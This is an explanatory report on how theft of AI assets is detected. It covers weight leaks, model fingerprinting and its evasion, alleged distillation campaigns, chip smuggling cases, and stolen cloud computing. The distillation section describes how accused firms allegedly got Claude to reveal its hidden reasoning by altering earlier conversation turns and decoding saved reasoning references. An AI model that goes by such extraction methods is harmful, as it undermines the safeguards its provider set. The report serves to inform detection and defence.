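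Some proposed defences would keep the weights in hardware that cannot release them in usable form. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what the field should do first, based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts. It places protecting weights with secure hardware while a model runs fourth in importance, and storing them in a tamper-resistant module eighth. Some of its authors work for Irregular, which ran the test environment in Anthropic's incidents. They disclose that the firm could profit from several of the recommendations, but do not list these two among them.

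Access logs record who opened the files, when and from which machine. They are most useful when few people have permission to open them, because unexpected entries stand out. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers tell regulators how many people have each level of access and how the company monitors them. They also note that some insiders work with versions of a model that lack the usual safety filters, so a thief who took those weights would not have to remove the refusals.

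Logs can contain evidence of copying long before anyone checks them. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. According to the indictment, he pasted material into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors alleged that he began in May 2022, and that Google found the uploads in his network history only after it learned, in December 2023, that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The files were not model weights, but the same method would get small pieces of a model past a system that looks for large transfers.

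### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

The two best-known leaks of weights both came to light because someone posted the files.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. Another person then proposed adding the link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Meta came close to confirming the leak when it told reporters that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it did not say who had leaked the files. The Verge reported firmer evidence from a researcher with legitimate access, who compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched.

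In the second case, outsiders first had to work out whose model it was. In late January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that it expected prompts in the format of the French developer Mistral and that its answers resembled those of Mistral's hosted model. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. A watermark is a hidden mark that can help an owner recognise its model or work out which customer received a copy.

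Both incidents were diversions as defined above, because the developer had given the weights to authorised recipients and the files then spread beyond them. A buyer who wanted a stolen model for private use would have no reason to post it. The public record therefore over-represents leaks by enthusiasts, and cannot show whether any intelligence service or rival company has secretly taken weights.

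### Fingerprints

An owner who suspects another company of running its model usually cannot inspect the files, because the company offers only a hosted service. The owner can still ask the service questions and check the replies for a *fingerprint*, a set of unusual answers by which an owner can recognise its model.

Some developers plant a fingerprint by training the model to answer a secret prompt with a phrase it would otherwise never produce. In *DNF* (2026), the phrase is "I AM A LIVE". Other methods leave the model unchanged and search for prompts that it already answers in a distinctive way. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such method, TRAP, in which a program searches for a string of characters that leads one model to a chosen answer while other models answer at random.

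Several prompts together can give very strong evidence. Suppose an owner has ten secret prompts, and an unrelated model gives the planned answer to each of them 1% of the time. The chance that it gives eight or more planned answers is

45 × 0.01⁸ × 0.99² + 10 × 0.01⁹ × 0.99 + 0.01¹⁰ ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁵,

or about one in 230 trillion. The 45 is the number of ways to choose which eight prompts match, and the 10 is the number of ways to choose nine. Even if an unrelated model gave each planned answer 3% of the time, the chance would be only about three in 100 billion.

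This calculation assumes that the matches are independent and that the planned answers are rare. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) warns that unrelated models may give the same answers to natural questions because they have learned the same public facts. If an unrelated model gave each planned answer half the time, it would match on eight or more of the ten prompts about 5.5% of the time. An investigator who tested 100 innocent models would wrongly accuse five or six on average.

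The owner may also cheat by putting thousands of questions to a competitor's model, picking ten that both models happen to answer alike, and claiming that these were its secret prompts. Researchers call this a false-claim attack, and the survey describes newer fingerprints designed to prevent it by fixing in advance what the answers must spell out. A simple safeguard is for the owner to deposit the sealed prompts and answers with a neutral party before the suspect model exists.

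### Whether the marks survive

A thief will probably alter a stolen model, perhaps by training it further, quantising it, removing some of its weights or merging it with another model. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) warns that any of these changes may weaken a fingerprint, and that the operator of a stolen model can also filter out prompts that look like a test.

Researchers usually measure how well a fingerprint survives by the *fingerprint success rate*, the share of secret prompts that still produce the planned answer. Published results from 2025 and 2026 differ considerably by method. According to *FPEdit* (2025), models quickly lose fingerprints added through ordinary training, because further training adjusts weights throughout the model and overwrites what it had learned. FPEdit instead changes a small, selected set of weights. *iSeal* (2025) reports that its encrypted fingerprint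 survived further training on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, about as well as an older method.

*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) makes the strongest claim. Its method, SIMPRINT, spreads the owner's signature over many harmless-looking questions and reconstructs it from the answers, even if some are missing or unclear. The paper reports a 100% success rate on three open-weight models, before and after every alteration the researchers tested. That is encouraging, but a thief can try alterations they did not test.

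Spreading the evidence over many questions makes sense even when most of the marks are lost. Suppose an owner plants 100 marks and further training destroys 90% of them, while an unrelated model gives each planned answer 1% of the time. If the owner requires eight matches before accusing anyone, it will recognise its own model about 79% of the time and accuse an unrelated one about eight times in a million.

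Inventors of these methods have an interest in reporting high success rates and finding weaknesses in older methods. According to the survey, TRAP still works after minor changes to a model. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting*, which proposes a replacement, reports that TRAP misses models after further training, quantisation or other modifications. Both may be right, depending on how much the model has changed.

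False-claim rates are harder to compare because the success rate leaves them out. A fingerprint could succeed every time on the owner's model and also match half of all other models. *iSeal* tested 100 samples on the model before adding the fingerprint, and tried to trigger the mark with three guessed keys. These checks are necessary but small. If none of 100 independent trials produced a false match, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and one unmarked model cannot represent every model an owner might accuse. A court would want the false-match rate across many unrelated models, including some trained on similar data.

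If a suspected copy's weights are public, an investigator can compare them directly with the original's. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between features of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and inferred that Huawei had built its model on Alibaba's. Huawei's research laboratory denied this. The correlation means little without knowing how high unrelated models score on the same test.

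Fingerprints are not much help against imitation. A model trained on another model's ordinary answers is not trained on the secret prompts, so it will not normally learn the planned replies. Fingerprints also cannot expose a thief who runs the stolen model privately, because the owner cannot send it the prompts.

### Recognising illicit distillation

Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, so it is not illicit in itself. The most valuable answers include the teacher's *reasoning trace*, the working it writes before its final reply, because the student can then learn the method as well as the result. Providers therefore often hide the trace or show only a summary.

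Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September Anthropic made further claims against these three and four others.

| Accused developer | Period | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
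| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

The September report also accuses SenseTime and MiniMax but gives no number of exchanges for either.

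Anthropic looks for repetition and coordination, because a single request from a distiller may be harmless. One such prompt asked Claude to act as a careful data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic saw variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Accounts tied to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and worked in step, as if a program were dividing the load among them.

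Linking the accounts to a company takes other evidence. Anthropic says details attached to the requests led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans, and saw nearly half the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Industry partners confirmed some of the links from their own records. Anthropic claims high confidence in these attributions, but it has not published the request details, so outsiders cannot check the most important step.

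The volume per account is an unreliable signal. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, which is roughly 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. Few people send that many, though software that uses Claude for programming might. But Anthropic says Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period, or between five and six a day per account, which is less than many ordinary users send.

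Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic treated a group of accounts as a single campaign because they shared one instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning. Anthropic attributes the campaign to "operators affiliated with Alibaba", which could include contractors as well as staff. The shared instruction is good evidence that the accounts had a common operator, but it does not show who the operator was. Some of the same accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies used the same reseller networks.

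Anthropic's figures for Alibaba rose sharply over the summer. In a 10 June letter to two senators, it reported 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Even if the September count covers all of these exchanges, more than 120 million remain for the following eight weeks. Either the campaign more than tripled its pace after Anthropic complained to Congress, or Anthropic later connected more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

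### Relayed customers and bought transcripts

In the September report, Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges as training data. Anthropic gives a figure of 23 million exchanges for all the distillation it attributes to Moonshot, but for the relayed requests it gives only a ten-day count of almost 300,000. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* treats the 23 million as the number of relayed requests.

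Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning by returning a coded reference that later requests can use to continue the conversation. The company says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Altering earlier parts of a conversation was a common way of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning, and Anthropic has since made this harder.

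A company can buy Claude transcripts from a reseller without using Claude itself, which leaves the provider no account to detect. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such transcripts but also used Claude to write its distillation software, which is probably how Anthropic found out. The evidence against MiniMax's second operation is weaker. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell firm and offered only American models on it, and infers that MiniMax wanted the users' conversations for training. A reseller might also leave out MiniMax's models because its customers want American ones.

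Some distillation becomes public because the people doing it write about it. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, many of which described training domestic models on answers from American ones. The documents show that the practice is common in China, including at universities, but not that each case broke a provider's terms.

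The search for distillers can also intrude on ordinary customers. Xataka reports that in March Anthropic began checking for signs such as Chinese time zones and proxy servers without telling users, and withdrew the checks after a researcher discovered them. A Chinese student in Europe might well have met those criteria. A university group that sends Claude the same kind of question 50,000 times to measure its accuracy might have met them too, since its traffic would be repetitive and high-volume.

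### What the counts prove

The totals measure traffic that Anthropic attributes to these campaigns, and some of it may not have been used for training. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude for its general AI research, and that most of the Zhipu traffic in one ten-day period was used to clean up text Zhipu had already collected. Nobody outside the accused companies knows how much of the traffic they trained on.

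Showing what the training achieved is harder still. Moonshot has denied that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model, and told China's National Business Daily in July that they came from changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. That month Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the American accusations and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. In September, Anthropic answered part of this criticism with a report describing how Moonshot had collected Claude's answers in the months around K3's release on 16 July. The report did not show how much those answers improved K3, and Moonshot could have both collected them and designed a better architecture.

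Delays at Chinese companies give some indirect evidence of copying. The Business Times carried a Reuters report that Zhipu's next flagship model was late, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. If so, Zhipu had been relying to some extent on the outputs of American models, but the claim comes from one unnamed person. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that he expected such safeguards to slow the refinement of existing models in the near term, whereas limits on computing power would do more to delay the large training runs behind new flagships.

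Accusations from others add some weight. According to VOA, OpenAI says it stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Exame reported that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an alert naming six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024. How much the alert adds depends on whether the agencies had their own evidence or relied on the developers' evidence.

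### The replies, and whether it is theft

Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request made outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Alibaba had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times about the June accusation when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, who called the charges an attempt to hold back China's progress. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

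China's Commerce Ministry said there was "no factual or legal basis" for the accusations about Kimi K3. CSET, which translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, notes that the ministry denies that Chinese companies distilled American models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. The second argument would matter only if the denial were false, and it does not address the fake accounts.

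American officials have used the word "theft" with some care. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. At meetings in Chengdu in July, Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that collecting American models' answers could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. Later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies that "cross the line". The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but an American official said it made no concrete commitments.

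One argument against calling it theft is that Anthropic sells Claude's answers to any paying customer, so they are hard to call secret. The hidden reasoning is different, because Anthropic takes steps to conceal it and, by its account, the distillers had to trick the model into revealing it. A weaker argument is that Anthropic still has everything it had before, which is also true of a company whose weights someone has copied.

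Anthropic's critics also point to its own record. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries, as Fortune (2026) noted in its coverage of the February accusations. Music publishers are still suing it for training on song lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic defends as fair use. This record does not affect the evidence about the accounts, but it makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that training on someone else's work without permission is theft in itself.

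Anthropic alleges that the reseller networks opened accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and used access keys stolen from legitimate customers. If this is true, the networks committed fraud whether or not distillation is legal, and cardholders and customers lost money. But a developer that bought answers from such a network could say it did not know how the network had obtained its accounts.

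## How diverted chips and stolen computing time are found

Unlike a copied model, a diverted server is missing from the location given in its paperwork, so an inspector who visits can in principle notice that it is gone. But people who divert servers know which documents exporters will ask for, and they can prepare the site for an inspection.

The US Commerce Department requires a licence to export the most powerful AI chips, or servers that contain them, to certain countries, including China. The rules change often. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) mentions President Trump's deals to let vetted customers in China have some of Nvidia's advanced chips. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the department said advanced chips for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand,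 Indonesia and Brazil would also need licences, unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States.

### The usual route

In most of their cases, American prosecutors describe a similar route that starts with a buyer that looks lawful. Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global in Texas in 2014, but the company was inactive until October 2024, when it began buying Nvidia chips from a vacant office suite with a fake address, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. In a Florida case, the buyer was Janford Realtor, a property firm that prosecutors say had never completed a property deal.

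The goods then go to a third country. Hsu sent his first load to Singapore in November 2024, and from there it went to Hong Kong. The intermediary in the third country often signs papers falsely naming itself as the *end user*, the party that will run the machines. The goods do reach that country, so the exporter's delivery records are accurate for the first leg of the journey. In a Los Angeles case, shipments left with apparently valid papers for Malaysia or Singapore, and exports to those countries needed no licence at the time. A customs officer who compared the boxes with their papers would have found nothing wrong.

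Smugglers also disguise the goods. Hsu's shipping papers listed adapter cards and ordinary computer servers. Prosecutors say workers in New Jersey replaced Nvidia's labels on chips with labels for "SANDKYAN", a company that does not exist.

### What each check can catch

Sellers can vet buyers before shipping anything, though they earn money on every customer they approve. A supplier in North Carolina sold to Hao Global even though a search of public records would have raised doubts about the company. Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the goods could not leave the country without a licence, but a smuggler can easily sign such a statement. *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, published by the trade publication CRN, reports that, according to Nvidia, the would-be smugglers in a case from March 2026 failed its checks and received no chips from it. If that account is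 right, vetting worked in that case, but the case is not evidence about buyers who pass the checks or about chips that reach smugglers through server builders and distributors.

Payments are harder to disguise, because the Chinese customer has to pay someone. Hao Global had almost no assets, and the US attorney in Houston said more than $50 million in wire transfers from companies and people tied to China funded its purchases, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The supplier and the banks could each see part of this, but investigators often connect the parts only afterwards. An intermediary with a real business can also obscure the link by paying the supplier from its own account and collecting from China separately.

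A machine's serial number can be traced to its first buyer. If a server sold to a Malaysian firm breaks down in Shenzhen and its operator asks the maker for a repair, the maker can use the serial number to discover the diversion, so smugglers' customers have good reason to avoid the maker. Reuters reported in July 2025 that independent workshops in Shenzhen were busy repairing banned Nvidia chips. A serial number on a sticker proves little, since anyone can move a sticker. A number read electronically from the chip, and confirmed with a secret key stored inside it, is much harder to fake, but someone has to switch the machine on to read it.

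Informants and undercover agents can see what false paperwork conceals, because diversion needs people to relabel, repack and drive the goods and sign the documents. Benlin Yuan, an executive at a Virginia company with a Beijing owner, is accused of helping to recruit inspectors for mislabelled chips and telling them not to reveal that the goods were going to China. Any of those inspectors could become a witness. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay rewards for credible tips, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). The bill still needed the House's approval.

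Officials can also visit the declared destination after delivery, a check the Commerce Department calls a post-shipment verification. The Super Micro case is the best-documented example of people preparing for such a visit.

### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three men: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Sun has since pleaded guilty, while the charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations.

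According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for the firm's own use. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States, then shipped to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and on to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

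Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* treats all $2.5 billion of orders as diverted, but the total diverted could be anywhere from $510 million to $2.5 billion. At an assumed price of $300,000 for a server with eight chips, $510 million would buy 1,700 servers.

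Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits as the orders grew, according to the indictment as recounted in NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly had the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

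In August 2025 auditors recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say these were non-working replicas that the conspirators had set out in a rented warehouse after the real machines had left. One auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer, according to EconoTimes. Some of the replicas were used again in December, when the Commerce Department came to inspect. Before the inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and moving them to the replicas and their boxes. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions.

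Switching on a few machines would have exposed the dummy servers, which a count of boxes and stickers could not. If only a tenth of the 2,107 servers had been dummies, an inspector who tested ten at random would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and testing thirty would have raised the chance to 96%. If all were dummies, one test would have been enough. Electricity supply is another check. A server of this kind draws about 10 kilowatts or more under load, so 2,107 of them need at least 21 megawatts before cooling. A warehouse with an ordinary power supply cannot be running them, though a buyer can claim that they are in storage until a data centre is ready.

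The Justice Department did not say in its announcement how the investigation began. The dummies allegedly passed the company's audit, but the department had the evidence to bring charges about three months after the December inspection.

Supermicro is not a defendant (*Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026) and calls itself a victim of the scheme. It has cut ties with the three men, and Liaw has left the board. It also says it dismissed several employees after an internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

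Sun pleaded guilty in autumn 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and he is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027. His plea does not establish what Liaw knew, and Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro. By December, EconoTimes listed Liaw's next court date as 3 May 2027. Chang remains in Taiwan, out of the prosecutors' reach.

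Other governments have since opened inquiries. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November that it was investigating possible false declarations in server purchases, and complained that Super Micro had given it only limited cooperation. The company says it has been responsive. In a separate Taiwanese case, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people in August, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China.

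### Other American prosecutions

The table lists the other cases that federal prosecutors have made public since November 2025. The first comes from the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, with shipment details from Fortune (2025) and the value from OODA Loop's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China*. The two Texas cases are part of Operation Gatekeeper, which the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* described in December 2025.

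| Case and date made public | Value | Alleged or admitted route | How officers caught or stopped it | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, four defendants, November 2025 | About $3.9 million | Janford Realtor in Tampa ordered chips for buyers in China; 400 A100 chips arrived in two shipments | Officers stopped the third and fourth shipments | All four charged |
| Texas, Hsu and Hao Global, December 2025 | $160.8 million bought or sought, of which about $50 million reached China | North Carolina supplier to Singapore and Malaysia, then Hong Kong and China | Commerce agents stopped 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025 | Both pleaded guilty; sentencing due February 2026 |
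| Texas, Gong and Yuan, December 2025 | Over $30 million seized | Chips relabelled "SANDKYAN" in New Jersey warehouses | An undercover agent watched the relabelling; agents seized the goods the next day | Both arrested and charged |
| Servers for a Thai company, three defendants, March 2026 | No chips supplied, by Nvidia's account | Servers to go to Thailand, then China | The buyers failed Nvidia's customer checks, by its account | All three indicted |

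In the Florida and Texas cases, officers stopped goods or watched smugglers at work inside the United States. American officers can search a warehouse in New Jersey with a warrant, but in Southeast Asia they depend on the host country's cooperation and on whatever the buyer agrees to show them.

Several headlines report that Hsu smuggled $160 million of chips, but that sum includes chips he tried to buy. Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth got through. Tom's Hardware also mentions an arrest in California over $300 million of Nvidia servers. That case would be larger than any in the table, though prosecutors' figures for alleged orders and actual deliveries can differ just as much there.

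Charges do not always lead to quick convictions. EconoTimes reports that five American cases with 14 defendants have produced guilty pleas and judgments, but also one ruling that excluded key evidence. In June 2026 a Houston judge delayed the trial in a chip-smuggling case. He had ordered the Justice Department to produce unpublished White House communications on China policy, then withdrew the order. Those communications might have helped a defendant argue that the government itself was allowing comparable sales.

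### How many chips get through

Prosecutions give only a minimum for the number of smuggled chips. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. It relied on indirect evidence, much of it journalists' reporting on smuggling networks. The estimate supports the claim that smuggling was substantial, but its range is too wide to show whether smuggling rose or fell from one year to the next.

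The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its export controls that spring. It based this on sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals. If the Super Micro allegation is true, a single intermediary accounted for half that sum in about three weeks. Either that scheme made up most of the trade for a time, or the real total was well above $1 billion.

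The American cases suggest a rough total of nearly 16,000 chips. If $510 million bought 1,700 servers with eight chips each, Company-1 passed on about 13,600 chips in those weeks. Hsu's $50 million would add around 1,700 at $30,000 a chip, and the Florida group another 400. The total is about a ninth of the median estimate for 2024 alone, although most of these shipments took place in 2025. The estimate is too uncertain to show what share of diverted chips officials catch, and the real Super Micro total may be several times larger. Most of the chips in this count had also reached China before anyone announced charges.

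### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip that could show its location would make stickers and staged warehouses much less useful to smugglers. In the leading proposal, a trusted computer at a known place, called a *landmark*, sends the chip a random number and times the reply. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware before returning it.

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. Because the message has to travel both ways, each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most about 100 kilometres, so a chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. The southern tip of Hainan, the closest part of China's main territory, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds or more. The chip is therefore not in mainland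 China or on Hainan.

A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot send it before the random number arrives. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves very little, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. For example, if a chip 700 kilometres away were connected by 1,050 kilometres of cable, its reply would take 10.5 milliseconds even if nothing else delayed it. Using several landmarks reduces this problem, because the chip must lie within the maximum distance calculated from each one.

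The method has other limits:

- If someone extracts a chip's secret key, a computer in Malaysia can answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. The whole check depends on the hardware keeping that key.
- Signals travel about half as fast again through air as through ordinary fibre, so someone with a private radio link could answer in 10 milliseconds from up to 1,500 kilometres.
- Near a border the test has to be very tight. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out.
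- A chip that is offline cannot answer. Silence could mean smuggling, a broken machine, or a lawful owner who keeps sensitive systems off the internet.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location, partly from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia described it as an optional program that customers could install to monitor their own machines, starting with its recent Blackwell chips. Large lawful operators may find it useful, but smugglers have no reason to install it.

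The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of check. A July 2025 draft amendment from the House Rules Committee (2025) would have let exporters comply in several ways, including on-site audits, certification by a US-headquartered company that kept control of the chips, or timed messages to a landmark. An August version required the Commerce Department to mandate location verification within a year of enactment, using technology that was "feasible and appropriate" at the time. It also added a requirement that licence holders notify the department. The choice of method matters because an audit is the kind of check that the dummy servers allegedly defeated.

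The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that without location checks officials must choose between broad restrictions, which push foreign buyers towards Chinese chips, and more exports, which allow more smuggling. It also says the timed check protects privacy, which is largely true of the measurement, since it reveals only a distance, not what the chip is computing. Buyers may still dislike American hardware that reports to an American server, and Nvidia has publicly opposed building secret access or remote shutdown into its chips. These features are separate from a location check, but a foreign customer would have to take the maker's word that the chip lacked them.

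A House committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* from The Lobby News. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that senators planned to add the bill to the annual defence policy bill, whose passage was still uncertain.

### Computing for rent

Checking a chip's location does not show who is using it remotely. *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reported that Nvidia's partners had set up data centres in places such as Malaysia that Alibaba and other customers could use remotely. The servers could pass every inspection, and renting them need not break any rule. The article also reported that the Justice Department was investigating one of those partners, Megaspeed, over alleged chip smuggling. Megaspeed, which says it is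 compliant, has hired lawyers to look into the allegations.

Only the cloud provider is well placed to notice a customer who is not allowed to rent its chips. The provider can ask who owns the customer, where the customer's staff log in from and what they want the chips for, much as a bank checks a new client. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. For a provider in Malaysia with no American parent, a similar requirement would have to come from local law or be a condition of buying the chips.

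Large rentals are hard to hide from the provider. Training a big model on 8,000 chips for 30 days uses 5.76 million chip-hours, which costs $14.4 million at an assumed $2.50 an hour. If a small company pays such a bill, that should raise the same question as Hao Global's wire transfers. The provider can also see that the machines ran at a steady high load for weeks and exchanged large amounts of data, which is typical of training. The traffic alone does not reveal whose model it was, and a customer can split smaller jobs among several providers so none of them sees anything unusual.

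A provider has little incentive to look closely at a large customer that pays on time. It has more reason to investigate a stolen account, because it or its customer may have to pay the bill.

### Stolen computing time

A cloud customer usually controls its machines with *access keys*, long strings of characters that programs use in place of a password. Anyone who copies a key can start machines at the owner's expense. Thieves have long used stolen accounts to generate cryptocurrency, and they now also use them to run AI models or sell access to them. In 2024 the security company Sysdig named this newer practice "LLMjacking", after large language models, and estimated that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

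An unexpected rise in the bill is often the simplest sign of stolen computing time. If a company normally spends $500 a day on computing and suddenly spends $20,000, a spending limit can stop the theft within minutes. But a thief who takes $50 a day from each of 400 companies also gets $20,000 a day, and each company may mistake the increase for normal variation. Providers can also look for machines starting in regions that a customer never uses, or for keys used from a new network address. However, a firm that has just hired a team abroad may legitimately produce all of these signs.

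Fireworks AI, which hosts openly published models for other businesses, had two breaches in October 2026 that show how theft of computing time can overlap with theft of data. The company had more than 10,000 customers.

Uber, one of those customers, said in a notice that the first breach happened on 9 October. Attackers used internal credentials stolen from Fireworks to reach Uber's data, including drivers' licences, according to Engadget's *Uber drivers' information stolen in a third-party hack*. Fireworks attributed the attack to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models. Credentials that open many customers' accounts are valuable to a group like this even if it doesn't want the customers' data.

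The second breach began on 23 October with a security failure at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines, according to Fireworks' statement of 9 November, which Inc. Russia summarised. The next day the intruders used that failure to enter Fireworks' development systems and ran an unauthorised computing job, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks says it noticed the suspicious activity the same day and closed the serious flaws it knew of.

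Fireworks listed datasets, billing details without card numbers, and model weights among the data exposed. Many of the models it serves are already public, so the sensitive weights were probably those that customers had adapted with their own data. The intruders took tens of thousands of files, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. Fireworks suspects that they wanted to sell access to models, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*. The company has not identified the intruders, and its published account does not make clear what the workload was meant to compute.

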